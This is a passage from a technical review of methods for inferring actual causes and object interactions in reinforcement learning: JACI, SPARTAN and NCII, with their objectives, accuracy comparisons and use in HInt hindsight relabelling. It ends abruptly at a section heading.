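| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The masks "block and action" and "block and velocity" both have length 2 and allow perfect predictions on the recordings, so they give the same value of the objective. Which one JACI selects may therefore depend on how training started. But changing the velocity alone would never move the block, so the velocity fails contrastive necessity. If JACI selected it, an agent using JACI's answers would wrongly learn that the velocity shown on the screen moves the block.

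Recording some steps in which the action and velocity differ would not fully solve the problem. The mask network takes the whole state as input, so it can select the action where the two differ and the velocity where they agree. This adds no prediction error and no length. The objective doesn't require the network to select the action everywhere, though that may be easier to learn.

A related problem is that the choice of mask can carry information about the factors it hides. In the mover world with 12 states, the exhaustive search gave the intended answer at a cost of 14, but the following masks allow perfect predictions at a cost of 9.

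| Mover at | Obstacle at | Mask | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 2 | Nothing | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Nothing | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Mover alone | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | Mover alone | 2 |
| 2 or 3 | Anywhere | Mover alone | One place further |

With these masks, the obstacle is never a cause, even when it blocks the mover. The predictions are still correct because $h$ uses the obstacle's position to choose the mask. For example, when the mover is at 0, $f$ receives the mover's position only if the obstacle is in the way, so it can correctly predict that the mover will stay at 0. No other set of masks with perfect predictions passes fewer inputs to $f$ in total, because an empty mask can give only one prediction, and no outcome occurs in more than three states.

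The exhaustive search rejects these masks because an empty mask fails the necessity test. JACI has no such test. Training may never find such a contrived solution, and JACI's measured accuracy suggests it often doesn't. But then the good results depend on how the networks learn, because the objective doesn't rule that solution out.

### The 2024 accuracy comparison

Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JACI with the gradient test, attention weights and random resampling, which tries random values for each factor in a forward model. Most of the tests used artificial worlds called Random Vectors, in which each factor is usually a list of four numbers between −1 and 1. The outcome nearly always depends on a background factor, and it also depends on the candidate causes when a certain combination of values exceeds a threshold. The researchers labelled the candidates as causes when the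 combination exceeded the threshold and as non-causes otherwise.

Each of these worlds provided 90,000 states for training and 10,000 for testing. There were also two game-like environments: a two-dimensional pushing task with three obstacles, and Mini-Breakout, which has a paddle, a ball and three bricks. For these, the settings list 500,000 frames, and the labels came from the simulator's record of which objects interacted.

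The researchers helped the rival methods by using the true answers to choose their thresholds, which would not be possible in practice. They also trained the attention network to concentrate on fewer inputs, since it otherwise tended to spread its attention evenly. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Domain | JACI | Gradients | Attention | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | 3.6 | 8.8 | 48 | 42 |
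| Two causes | 2.6 | 27 | 50 | 42 |
| Three separate causes | 4.5 | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| Three causes acting jointly | 2.0 | 17 | 50 | 44 |
| One cause, 20 numbers per factor | 7.7 | 8.0 | 43 | 45 |
| One cause, rarely active | 0.2 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| Chain of causes | 9.3 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| Pushing | 13 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Mini-Breakout | 3.6 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

JACI had the lowest error in every setting, though its lead over gradients was negligible with 20 numbers per factor. Gradients did well with one cause but much worse with several. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of finding one threshold that suits every cause.

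A method that always gave the same answer would have an error of about 50% in most of the Random Vectors worlds, because the gate is open about half the time. Attention and resampling did barely better. In the world with a rarely active cause, the gate is open less than 10% of the time, so always answering "not a cause" gives an error below 10%. Resampling's 7.7% error in that world may therefore be no better than always giving that answer, but JACI's 0.2% is clearly better.

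In the recordings, the pusher touched the block less than 10% of the time, and interactions in Mini-Breakout occurred in less than 1% of steps. The researchers resampled the test states so that about half contained an interaction. But four objects can deflect the ball in Mini-Breakout, and usually only one does at a time. If the researchers scored each object separately, as they scored each possible cause in Random Vectors, "cause" would be the correct answer only about one time in eight. Always answering "not a cause" would then give an error of about 12.5%, which is lower than attention's 16% and resampling's 35%. In the pushing task, the same strategy would give an error of roughly 20 to 30%, since a push involves the action, the pusher and sometimes one of the obstacles. JACI has a lower error than this strategy in both environments, but the difference is smaller than it would be against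 a baseline of 50%.

None of these results shows that the shared network made JACI's answers more faithful to necessity. Showing that would require comparing JACI with a version that has separate networks for each factor but is otherwise unchanged. The good results could equally come from learning the masks together with the forward model, or from the penalty on mask length. In the game-like environments, they could also come from training JACI on more of the rare interactions. The researchers did this without using the labels, by giving extra weight to states where a model given only the outcome's own previous state predicted badly.

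### Why resampling did so badly

The poor results for resampling are also why Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not test necessity explicitly in JACI. They say resampling failed partly because the best threshold could change from one training run to the next, and because some of the randomly generated states in Mini-Breakout can't occur. They think the main problem is that networks trained on observed values often overfit to them and predict badly for counterfactual ones.

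That may be true, but the way they scored the predictions could also have contributed to the failure. The main text describes the score as the variance of the predictions across the random values. An appendix describes it as the average distance between those predictions and the observed outcome. The printed formula averages the size of the predictions, without subtracting anything. Random resampling discards the factor's observed value, so unless the score includes the observed outcome, it will be the same whatever that value was.

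A one-number version of Random Vectors shows the effect. Let the outcome be $y = c$ if $a \le 0$ and $y = c + a$ if $a > 0$, where $c$ is fixed and $a$ lies between −1 and 1. Suppose we know this equation and draw new values of $a$ uniformly from this range.

| Observed $a$ | Label | Alternatives that change the outcome | Variance of predictions | Average distance from observed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
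| −0.5 | Not a cause | 50% | 0.104 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | Cause | 100% | 0.104 | 0.375 |

The variance is the same in both rows, so no threshold on it could separate them, even with a perfect model. The average distance is $0.25 + a^2/2$ for any positive $a$ and 0.25 otherwise, so a threshold just above 0.25 would give the right label in nearly every case.

If the program used the variance, we would expect an error close to 50% in the one-cause world, whether or not the network had overfitted. The observed 42% is consistent with this, because the gate also depends on the background factor, which provides a clue. If the program used the average distance, overfitting becomes a more likely explanation. The researchers know the true equations of Random Vectors, so they could settle this by running the resampling test on those equations. Without that check, the results don't show that testing necessity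 explicitly on a learned model is hopeless.

### What the labels measure

The one-number example also shows that the labels don't measure contrastive necessity. When $a$ is −0.5, the gate is closed and the label is "not a cause". But any positive value of $a$ would have opened the gate and changed the outcome, so $a$ passes the contrastive test. A method that detected contrastive necessity perfectly would output "cause" for every value of $a$ and be marked wrong half of the time. The labels record whether the factor affects the outcome in the observed state. This is closer to what functional actual causes are meant to identify, and probably more useful to an agent, but low error on these labels is not evidence that JACI enforces necessity.

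Contact labels also have the opposite problem: they include causes that made no difference. In the pushing task, the action and the pusher are labelled as causes of the block's next position whenever the action would bring the pusher into the block, even if an obstacle holds the block still. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that a fully blocked block behaves just like one that nothing touches. JACI can then predict from the block's own position that it will stay put, and the penalty on mask length favours leaving out the other factors. Leaving them out is scored as an error because it disagrees with the labels. But in the one-dimensional pusher world, the pusher fails the contrastive test when the obstacle blocks the push, so the label would conflict with necessity. Some of JACI's 13% error in pushing may therefore come from the labels.

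Chuck, Feng and colleagues also treated contact as the correct label for an interaction in their physical environments. They found that an agent trained with inferred interactions sometimes did better than one trained with the contact labels. They suggest that the inference may reject contacts that barely change the object's motion. If a robot brushes against a block and the block hardly moves, an agent has little to learn from that contact.

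### Where JACI fails

Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the mask network's tendency to get stuck at all zeros or all ones as JACI's main limitation. Avoiding it requires careful tuning of the learning rates and of $\hat\beta$. JACI's training doesn't use the true causes, but a researcher who didn't have them as labels would have trouble telling a correctly sparse mask network from a collapsed one.

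JACI's failure in the chain world, where one factor affects a second and the second affects the outcome, is unexplained. The reported error was 9.3% with a spread of 7.6 points, so some runs probably went much worse than others. The researchers had expected JACI to sometimes pick the first factor instead of the second, because the first helps to determine the second, but this didn't happen. They also considered whether the chain world's lack of a background factor was to blame, but this seemed unlikely because removing that factor from the other worlds tended to improve the results. They conclude that more experiments are needed.

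JACI did less well in the 2025 comparison by Chuck, Feng and colleagues, which covered more environments. They trained every method on one or two million states and weighted the test data so that interactions made up half of it. The errors are again percentages.

| Environment | JACI | Gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, one factor | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Artificial, two factors | 2.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
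| Artificial, six factors | 27.3 | 40.2 | 35.4 |
| Two colliding shapes | 15.3 | 13.7 | 28.6 |
| Six colliding shapes | 30.6 | 24 | 18.4 |
| Robot air hockey | 16.9 | 47.5 | 39.8 |
| Robot arm pushing a block | 6.2 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 19.7 | 34.6 | 21.8 |

JACI remained very accurate with one or two factors in the artificial worlds, but its error rose to 27.3% with six. With six colliding shapes, it had the highest error of the three methods, which suggests it may be less reliable in rooms with many objects. JACI still did far better than gradients and attention when a robot arm pushed a block.

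Attention's error in the simplest artificial world was 4.8% in the 2025 study, compared with 48% in 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the worlds were not identical and the 2025 study used about eleven times as much training data. Even so, a tenfold difference suggests that the 2024 result reflects the particular attention network used more than attention in general.

### Sparse connections in a transformer

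*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) applied a similar idea to transformers. It samples a 0 or 1 for each pair of objects in each layer, with a probability that depends on the current state, and a 0 blocks direct flow of information between them. It uses these values, rather than attention weights, to identify causes. Information can still travel indirectly, for example from a paddle to a ball in one layer and from the ball to a wall in the next. SPARTAN therefore counts the routes between objects across all layers, and training keeps the expected number low.

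Like JACI, SPARTAN balances sparsity against prediction error, and too strong a penalty can remove every connection. Lei and colleagues handle this by setting a target: the error of a fully connected model. Training minimizes the number of routes subject to that target, using

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_\theta\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{routes}\big] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{error}] - \text{target}\big),$$

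where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. When the error is above the target, $\lambda$ rises and accuracy counts for more. Once the error falls below it, $\lambda$ falls and training removes more connections. This is the behaviour that Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues wanted from their adaptive weight, and here the equation produces it.

Lei and colleagues measured accuracy by counting the arrows one would have to add or delete to turn the learned graph into the true one. For the plain transformer, they used the attention threshold that gave it the best score.

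| Environment | SPARTAN | Plain transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Pong with altered rules | 1.51 | 6.37 |
| CREATE, a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons | 1.17 | 6.29 |
| Recorded road traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 |

SPARTAN's predictions were as accurate as the plain transformer's or slightly better, so the transformer's extra connections contributed little. The traffic result is less certain because the "true" causes are people's judgments of which vehicles mattered to a driver, and Lei and colleagues call these labels subjective. They don't compare SPARTAN with JACI, and the two methods' scores use different units, so it isn't clear which is more accurate.

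SPARTAN's objective also rewards sparse prediction without testing necessity, so it would allow the same tie between the action and the displayed velocity. Its training data could help in practice. For Pong and CREATE, Lei and colleagues included environments with altered rules, such as different gravity, and gave the model a label for each recording's environment, but not for the objects the change affected. An environment with a broken velocity display would separate the two factors, but in states where the two still agreed, SPARTAN could use either one without any extra penalty. Lei and colleagues make no theoretical claim about when the true graph can be recovered if the set of objects varies between scenes.

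The SPARTAN paper did run one test with changed states, removing every object that was not a true cause of a given object's motion and measuring how much the prediction error changed. The plain transformer's error changed by 1,140% in Pong and 33% in traffic, while SPARTAN's changed by less than 22% in traffic. So SPARTAN relies less on irrelevant objects, but the test left the true causes in place, so it couldn't show whether the outcome would have been different without them.

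## Testing necessity by removing an object (2025)

Null Counterfactual Interaction Inference (NCII), a method by Chuck, Feng and colleagues, removes a candidate cause and checks whether the observed outcome would still have been as probable. The test that Lei and colleagues ran on SPARTAN removed only objects that weren't causes. NCII brings back the explicit necessity test that JACI lacked, but it tries only one alternative, the object's absence, whereas the resampling test tried random alternative values for a factor.

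### The null counterfactual

Chuck, Feng and colleagues assume that every factor $i$ has a null state, which stands for its absence from the environment. Let $s \circ s_i$ be the observed state with factor $i$ in its null state and every other factor unchanged. Factor $i$ interacts with factor $j$ in a particular transition if

$$p(s'_j \mid s) \neq p(s'_j \mid s \circ s_i),$$

where $s'_j$ is the next state that factor $j$ actually reached. In words, the observed outcome would have had a different probability if factor $i$ had not been there.

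Contrastive necessity holds if any alternative value, however far-fetched, would have changed the outcome. The null counterfactual test uses only one alternative, and the two tests often give different results.

| What happened | Candidate | Would some other value have changed the outcome? | Would removal have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pusher moved the block, with the obstacle 300 places behind | Obstacle | Yes | No |
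| The obstacle stopped the pusher from moving the block | Obstacle | Yes | Yes |
| The rocket launched, with the bird far from the wiring | Bird | Yes | No |
| The chatbot repeated its user's message | Engineer | Yes | No |
| The ball rolled half a unit towards a wall one unit away | Wall | Yes | No |

Removing an object therefore avoids the Queen of England problem without a normality ranking or an α threshold. It also allows the conclusion that nothing interacted with a block that stayed put, which the definition of functional actual causes rules out.

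In the mover world with 12 states, removal gives the same answer as the exhaustive search. Without an obstacle, the mover always advances, so removing the obstacle changes the outcome only in the two states where it blocks the mover. NCII always counts an object as affecting its own next state, so the masks are "both" in those two states and "mover" in the other ten. Removal takes 12 comparisons, far fewer than the exhaustive search.

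Removing an object can't identify omissions as causes. If you neglect to water your flowers and they die, removing you wouldn't have saved them, and neither would removing the Queen. The test therefore counts neither of you as a cause. This may not matter for an agent learning to push blocks, but it would matter for one that should have caught a falling cup.

The test also depends on what "absent" means. A ball can be missing from a room, but it's much less clear what it would mean for the room's temperature or the angle of a cupboard door to be missing. It's also unclear what it would mean for the agent's action to be absent, because applying zero force is itself an action. And since the test removes the whole object, it can show that a ball affected a block but not whether the ball's speed or position mattered.

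### From recordings to interactions

NCII needs a forward model that can predict what happens when an object is missing. The basic version learns this from recordings of an environment that contains different objects on different occasions. Each recording comes with a list $v$ of zeros and ones that says which objects were present. The method then works as follows:

1. Train the forward model $f$ to give a high probability to the recorded next states, masking the objects that were absent.
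2. For a recorded transition, compute the log-probability that $f$ gives to factor $j$'s actual next state. Then mask factor $i$ too, and compute it again.
3. Label the pair as an interaction if masking $i$ lowered the log-probability by more than a threshold, $\epsilon_{\text{null}}$.
4. Train a second network, the interaction network $h$, to predict these labels from the state and action.
5. Train $f$ again, using the masks that $h$ produces instead of the list $v$, and repeat from step 2.

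The labels for one transition form a table with a row for each factor, a column for each factor and one more column for the action. Chuck, Feng and colleagues give three reasons for training $h$ instead of using the test's results directly. The trained $h$ may generalize better than a test based on an inaccurate forward model. It fills in the whole table in one run, while the number of comparisons the test needs grows with the square of the number of factors. It also produces probabilities, which make training smoother than hard zeros and ones.

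One version of NCII uses PointNet, which turns each object into an embedding before combining them. It hides an object by masking its embedding, which keeps "absent" distinct from "at position zero". Another version uses a graph network and deletes the object's node and its connections. A transformer version was less accurate, with an error of 4.9% in an artificial world with two factors, compared with 1.4% for the other two. Blocking attention to an object in one layer doesn't stop information about it from spreading in later layers.

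### The printed formula and its threshold

The paper's text describes a comparison of two log-likelihoods, but its formula takes the log of a difference. The intended test is presumably

$$\log f(\text{with } i)[s'_j] - \log f(\text{without } i)[s'_j] > \epsilon_{\text{null}},$$

while the printed one is $\log\big(f(\text{with } i) - f(\text{without } i)\big) > \epsilon_{\text{null}}$. These can give opposite answers. The numbers below are probability densities, which can exceed 1 when a model makes a precise prediction about a continuous value. The threshold is 1, the value used in the experiments.

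| Density with the factor | Density without it | Difference of the logs | Log of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.08 (interaction) | −0.36 (none) |
| 50 | 40 | 0.22 (none) | 2.30 (interaction) |
| 50 | 50 | 0 (none) | Undefined |

An appendix has another version that takes the log of only the first density. The list of settings gives the threshold in "log-likelihood space", which fits the difference of the logs. The printed objective for $h$ also lacks a minus sign, so minimizing it as written would train $h$ to give the opposite of each label. The code is presumably correct on both points, since the published results would otherwise be hard to explain.

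The test also misses some interactions, because the definition counts any change in the outcome's probability and the test detects only drops. Suppose a net stops nine balls out of ten, and one ball gets through. Without the net, the ball would certainly have got through, so removing the net raises the probability of the outcome from 0.1 to 1. The net interacts with the ball under the definition, but the test doesn't detect this interaction. This can't happen if the environment has no randomness and the model is accurate, because the observed outcome already has probability 1.

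A threshold of 1 means that the outcome has to be about 2.7 times as probable with the factor as without it. Suppose the model predicts one coordinate with a normal distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$, is exactly right when the factor is present, and is off by $d$ when it is masked. The log-probability then falls by $d^2/2\sigma^2$, so the test detects an interaction only if $d$ is greater than about $1.4\sigma$. The settings keep the variance at 0.001 or more in normalized units, so the smallest detectable shift is about 0.045. If a gripper brushes against a block and moves it less than that, the test doesn't count the contact as an interaction.

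Chuck, Feng and colleagues call the threshold "quite robust". Their study of it supports this for an artificial world with one factor, but not for Spriteworld, the environment of colliding shapes. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over three training runs.

| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, one factor | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
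| Colliding shapes | 5.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 27.4 | 43.5 |

With colliding shapes, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.5 more than tripled the error. When there are no labels to check against, the paper suggests computing the drop in log-probability for every recorded transition, sorting the drops into two clusters, and putting the threshold between the clusters' averages. This is sensible if the clusters are well separated, but a cluster of very rare interactions might be hard to find.

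### When the model has rarely seen the object absent

The test can't tell whether an outcome depends on an object or the model just predicts badly without it. Suppose a ball flies through empty space, far from a paddle that has no effect on its motion. If few recordings lacked a paddle, the forward model may predict the ball's motion poorly when the paddle is masked. If its prediction is off by $2\sigma$, the log-probability falls by 2, and NCII wrongly labels the paddle as interacting with the ball.

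Chuck, Feng and colleagues added the retraining loop to deal with this problem. Once $h$ has learned that distant paddles don't matter, it masks them throughout the recordings, so $f$ is trained on many examples of a ball's flight with the paddle masked. When the paddle does hit the ball, masking it leads $f$ to predict that the ball flies straight on, so $f$ correctly gives the observed bounce a low probability.

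The loop can also preserve mistakes. If $h$ wrongly detects an interaction in some states, it leaves the paddle unmasked in them. The masked input then stays unfamiliar to $f$, and the test may keep producing the same wrong label. If $h$ misses some bounces, it masks the paddle in those recordings, and $f$ learns that balls sometimes bounce with no paddle present. $f$ then predicts bounces better without the paddle, so the test is more likely to miss them too. The paper's accuracy results suggest that the loop usually settles on good labels, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

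### Simulated nulling

Most environments provide no recordings with objects missing, so Chuck, Feng and colleagues used what they call simulated nulling in all the physical environments. It uses a passive model that predicts an object's next state from its current state alone. If the passive model gives the actual next state a high probability, they assume that nothing interacted with the object during that step. Masking the other objects should then make no difference, so the program masks some of them at random and trains $f$ to predict the same next state.

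This works well for a pushed block. The forward model learns from many ordinary steps that a block stays still when the gripper is masked. When the gripper pushes the block, masking the gripper still makes the model predict that the block will stay still, so the block's actual movement looks improbable.

However, no object is actually removed. The model learns "absent" from the behaviour of objects whose motion was easy to predict, and some interactions are easy to predict. A block resting on a table stays still, and the passive model can predict that from the block's current position. The program will therefore sometimes mask the table, and $f$ learns that the block would stay in mid-air without it. NCII would then report that the table doesn't interact with the block.

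Real absences also protect against an error that simulated ones can allow. In the earlier simulator example, the displayed gripper velocity is indistinguishable from the action under JACI's objective. If some recordings lack the display, NCII's forward model must learn to predict the push from the action alone, so masking the velocity doesn't change the prediction and the test correctly rejects the velocity as a cause. With simulated nulling, the program masks objects only when the passive model predicts well, and it predicts badly during a push. The forward model may therefore come to rely on the displayed velocity during pushes, and the effect of masking it can look like an interaction.

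As in JACI's training, the passive model also helps to find rare interactions, which occur in 0.01% to 0.5% of steps in many of these environments. The program more often picks steps that the passive model predicts badly, so that they make up about 20% of the training examples.

### Accuracy in the 2025 comparison

The 2025 comparison in which JACI did badly with six colliding shapes also included NCII and Neural Contextual Decomposition (NCD). NCD, a 2023 method by Hwang and colleagues, looks for contexts in which some factors stop mattering. Chuck, Feng and colleagues trained each method five times and tested them all on the same data, half of which were interactions. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers and its standard error. Gradients and attention made more errors than the PointNet version of NCII in every environment.

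| Environment | NCII (PointNet) | NCII (graph) | JACI | NCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, one factor | 0.8 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.6 ± 0.1 | 30.3 ± 2.9 |
| Artificial, two factors | 1.4 ± 0.2 | 1.4 ± 0.2 | 2.0 ± 0.2 | 22.1 ± 3.4 |
| Artificial, six factors | 25.1 ± 5.8 | 26.3 ± 5.2 | 27.3 ± 4.7 | 31.1 ± 0.5 |
| Two colliding shapes | 4.5 ± 1.2 | 6.2 ± 3.9 | 15.3 ± 2.1 | 25.3 ± 1.7 |
| Six colliding shapes | 7.4 ± 4.3 | 8.3 ± 2.9 | 30.6 ± 1.3 | 16.0 ± 1.2 |
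| Robot air hockey | 11.3 ± 1.3 | 13.9 ± 2.8 | 16.9 ± 2.3 | 14.3 ± 1.4 |
| Robot arm pushing a block (Robosuite) | 5.1 ± 0.3 | 7.2 ± 1.6 | 6.2 ± 0.5 | 49.5 ± 3.3 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 7.2 ± 1.4 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 19.7 ± 2.2 | 39.2 ± 6.4 |

The paper claims a statistically significant reduction in errors compared with existing methods. This claim is convincing for colliding shapes and the kitchen, but not for the world with six factors, where the difference from JACI is much smaller than the uncertainty. When the robot arm pushed a block, NCII's lead was only about one percentage point, and the graph version did slightly worse than JACI.

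Every method struggled with six factors, possibly because the outcome in these worlds averages the contributions of the factors that can affect it. Each of the six contributes only a sixth of the average, so removing one barely shifts the outcome. NCII had less trouble with more complicated rules, with errors of 0.9% in nonlinear worlds with one factor and 2.3% in those with two.

NCII's largest leads over JACI came in environments where it had only simulated absences. Real absences were available only in the artificial worlds, where JACI did almost as well. The physical results are therefore good evidence for NCII's training procedure as a whole, but they don't show much about how well the model would predict the effect of actually removing an object.

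The researchers also tried NCII on images of the colliding shapes. Its error was 13.9%, compared with 18.1% for JACI. This was an easy version of the problem, because the simulator supplied the outline of each object and the networks also received its position and velocity.

Neither paper explains why attention's error in the world with one cause was ten times lower than in 2024. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues wrote that their attention network barely distinguished between its inputs, and suggested it may have had too little data. The larger data set in 2025 may have helped. The errors of JACI and gradients only about halved, but attention may need more data than they do. The two studies may also have used different attention networks, since they credit the method to different earlier work.

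The balanced test data make all of these methods look more reliable than they would be in use. Suppose NCII mislabels 5.1% of interactions and 5.1% of non-interactions in the arm task. (The paper doesn't report the two rates separately.) If interactions occur in 0.5% of cases, 100,000 cases contain 500 real interactions. NCII would find about 474 of them and report about 5,075 false ones, so about one in twelve reported interactions would be real. If interactions occur in 0.01% of cases, about one in 540 would be real.

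The physical labels also came from contacts rather than removals. A simulator can delete an object and rerun a step, so the researchers could have directly measured how often NCII was right about the null counterfactual. Contact is a reasonable substitute in most collisions, but not all. If a barrier stops a ball just short of a block, removing the barrier would change what happens to the block, even though the barrier never touches it.

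### Two supports

Testing necessity by removing one object at a time fails when another object would have the same effect, such as when a block rests on two supports and either could hold it up alone.

| Removed | What the block does | Interaction detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Left support | Stays up | No |
| Right support | Stays up | No |
| Both supports | Falls | Not tested |

NCII concludes that neither support interacts with the block, although the block would fall if both were removed. The but-for test has the same weakness, and the rocket with two thrusters has the same structure. An agent that wanted to use the left support elsewhere could safely rely on NCII's answer about it. If the agent relied on both answers and took both supports, the block would fall.

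In an appendix, Chuck, Feng and colleagues give a full definition of actual cause that handles this case better than their algorithm does. For a set of factors $X$ to be a null actual cause of an outcome, it must meet these conditions:

- $X$ and the outcome both happened.
- Removing $X$ would have changed the outcome.
- Removing any of the factors outside $X$ would have left the outcome unchanged.
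- No smaller part of $X$ meets the other conditions.

The two supports meet these conditions only as a pair. The definition also works when two robots must push together to move a heavy box. Removing either robot would leave the box where it was, so each meets the necessity condition, but neither is sufficient alone, so only the pair meets every condition. The stated aim is for an agent to identify all of the interacting factors, not just some.

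That reading follows the appendix's verbal description of sufficiency. The appendix's formula instead sets the other factors to their actual values, which in a one-step model reproduces what happened. Under the formula, each robot would be a complete cause by itself. The appendix also holds the background values fixed, whereas the main definition compares probabilities. This difference matters when transitions are random.

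Chuck, Feng and colleagues argue that their definition is much easier to check than earlier ones, because comparing with one null state replaces searching over alternative values and ways of dividing up the states. But the definition still requires a search over sets of factors. In a room with 12 factors, there are 11 other objects to remove one at a time, but 2,047 combinations of them.

Testing combinations would not be enough if the model had learned from simulated nulling. A block on two supports stays still, so the passive model predicts it well and the program sometimes masks both supports at once. The forward model then learns that the block stays up without support, so even the joint test would find no interaction. The retraining loop can cause the same error, because if $h$ has learned that neither support matters, it masks both in recordings where the block stays up.

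### Hindsight relabelling with interactions

Chuck, Feng and colleagues developed NCII for a practical purpose, which was to choose the attempts from which an agent should learn. Ordinary hindsight relabelling can reward a robot for leaving a block alone or, in air hockey, for missing the puck, since an attempt ends when the puck reaches the agent's end of the table. Hindsight Relabeling using Interactions (HInt) keeps only the attempts in which the agent influenced the target object:

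1. Draw a graph with a node for every factor and the action at every time step, and an arrow for each interaction from one step to the next. Every factor has an arrow to itself.
2. Find the time steps at which a path leads from an earlier action to the target object.
3. If there are none, don't relabel the attempt.
4. Otherwise, pick one of these steps at random and use the target's state at that step as the goal.

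Suppose a robot reaches a block on step 40 of an attempt. Its action moves the gripper and the gripper moves the block, which forms a path from the action to the block. Every later step also qualifies, even after the robot lets go, because the block's position still depends on its earlier position. If a puck slides down the table untouched, there is no such path, so HInt rejects the attempt.

A single falsely detected interaction can complete a path. For example, NCII might wrongly report that an object under the agent's control affected an obstacle, which later happened to hit the target. At a false-positive rate of 5.1% per step, an attempt of 100 steps would almost certainly contain at least one false positive if the errors were independent. The method can also require a minimum number of interactions before keeping an attempt. In tasks with obstacles, the researchers used a simpler rule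 that identifies the factor the action affects most and checks whether that factor interacts directly with the target. This rule would reject an attempt in which the gripper moved the target by pushing another object into it.

HInt learned at least as efficiently as the methods it was compared with, and needed as few as a quarter of the steps. Those methods included ordinary hindsight relabelling and exploration bonuses based on gradients and on causal action influence. HInt also removed many cases where the object started at the goal, which made the goals in the relabelled data more like those the agent would later have to reach. This supports the paper's explanation of why the filter helps.

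The gain in computing time was smaller, because HInt with NCII took about 62 hours to run 50 million steps in Spriteworld, compared with 23 for ordinary hindsight relabelling. With contact labels from the simulator, HInt took only 22 hours, so most of the extra time went to inferring interactions. NCII also needs its own training data. The accuracy tests used 2 million recorded states for the kitchen, where the agent trained for only 3 million steps. For a physical robot, though, reducing the number of attempts could matter much more than saving a few hours of computing.

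Chuck, Feng and colleagues don't expect HInt to help everywhere. Some walking tasks involve few important interactions, and in driving, an interaction with another object is usually something to avoid.

### What better control shows about the labels

NCII's labels can help an agent learn faster without being causally correct. In several environments, agents trained with NCII's labels did as well as agents trained with contact labels, and sometimes better, even though the two sets of labels disagreed in roughly 5% to 11% of the balanced test cases. The learning curves alone don't show whether a substantial number of wrong labels made little difference to control or the contact labels were wrong in ways that mattered.

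Control tolerates NCII's errors well partly because HInt keeps or discards whole attempts, so it makes little difference whether NCII detects a push on step 40 or step 43. In the simulator with the displayed velocity, suppose NCII wrongly reported that the velocity moved the block and that the action did not. There would still be a path from the action to the block, because the action sets the displayed velocity. HInt would keep the same attempts as before, and the agent would learn equally well despite the error.

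A detector with no counterfactuals could do just as well in some tasks. If only the robot can move the block, checking whether the block moved selects nearly the same attempts as a perfect necessity test. Air hockey is a better test of whether counterfactuals help, because the puck moves by itself. Even there, a rule based on sudden changes in the puck's velocity might be enough, unless obstacles also deflect it.

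The paper's main comparisons are between HInt and methods that don't filter hindsight goals by interactions, so they show the benefit of filtering more clearly than the benefit of NCII. Running HInt with labels from JACI, from gradients, and from a filter that keeps the same number of attempts at random could show how much the causal labels contribute.

Later work also focuses on control. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that learns both objects and their interactions from images. One policy then chooses which interactions to bring about and in what order, and another carries them out. The system learned from fewer samples and generalized better than other world models in simulated robot tasks, and the paper concludes that learning interactions explicitly is crucial for robust control. However, the learned interactions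 could be useful for control even if some of the causal labels were wrong. Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, give an agent intermediate goals that each change about one object, compared with about three for rival methods. They report a 150% increase in success over the strongest rival on their hardest task. This is evidence that planning around individual objects helps, but it doesn't test whether a necessity test identified the right causes.

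## When a learned model's counterfactuals can be trusted

Interaction labels can help an agent learn even if some of them are wrong, but explaining an accident or assigning blame requires the right answer about a particular event. A learned forward model can give the wrong answer for three reasons. The counterfactual input may be unlike the training data, it may describe a state that could never occur, or the environment may contain randomness that the data can't resolve. Better data and a better choice of alternatives help with the first two, but the third remains even with unlimited recordings and a perfect forward model.

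### Unfamiliar and impossible states

A network can predict recorded states accurately and still do badly on others. This may be why random resampling failed in 2024, and it can lead NCII to report false interactions when an object was rarely masked in training. The data must cover each action in the situations we want to ask about, not just in some situation. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of an autopilot that never turns hard, whose logs contain no evidence about what a hard turn would do. Accidents are especially likely to be missing from the data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set.

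Researchers can find these gaps by counting how often each action occurs in similar states. A hidden influence on the choice of action, like the patients' ages in the clinic's records, is harder to notice. If a skipper feels a current that the logs don't record and steers against it, a model trained on the logs will mix up the effects of the heading and the current. Choosing some actions at random fixes both problems. The state is harder to randomize, since nobody randomizes where the obstacles in a room stand.

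The test has to exclude impossible states, because no amount of data can cover them. If we move an obstacle to where a block already is, the forward model still returns a prediction, but no correct answer exists to compare it with. A simulator doesn't help much either, because a physics engine typically forces overlapping solids apart in a way that no real objects would move. A similar problem arises if we change a door's angle but leave its handle where it was.

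One way to exclude them is to change only the action, since a robot can usually attempt any action within its motors' range. Causal action influence and the counterfactual world models discussed below both do this, but such methods can't test the influence of one object on another.

### The same noise or new noise

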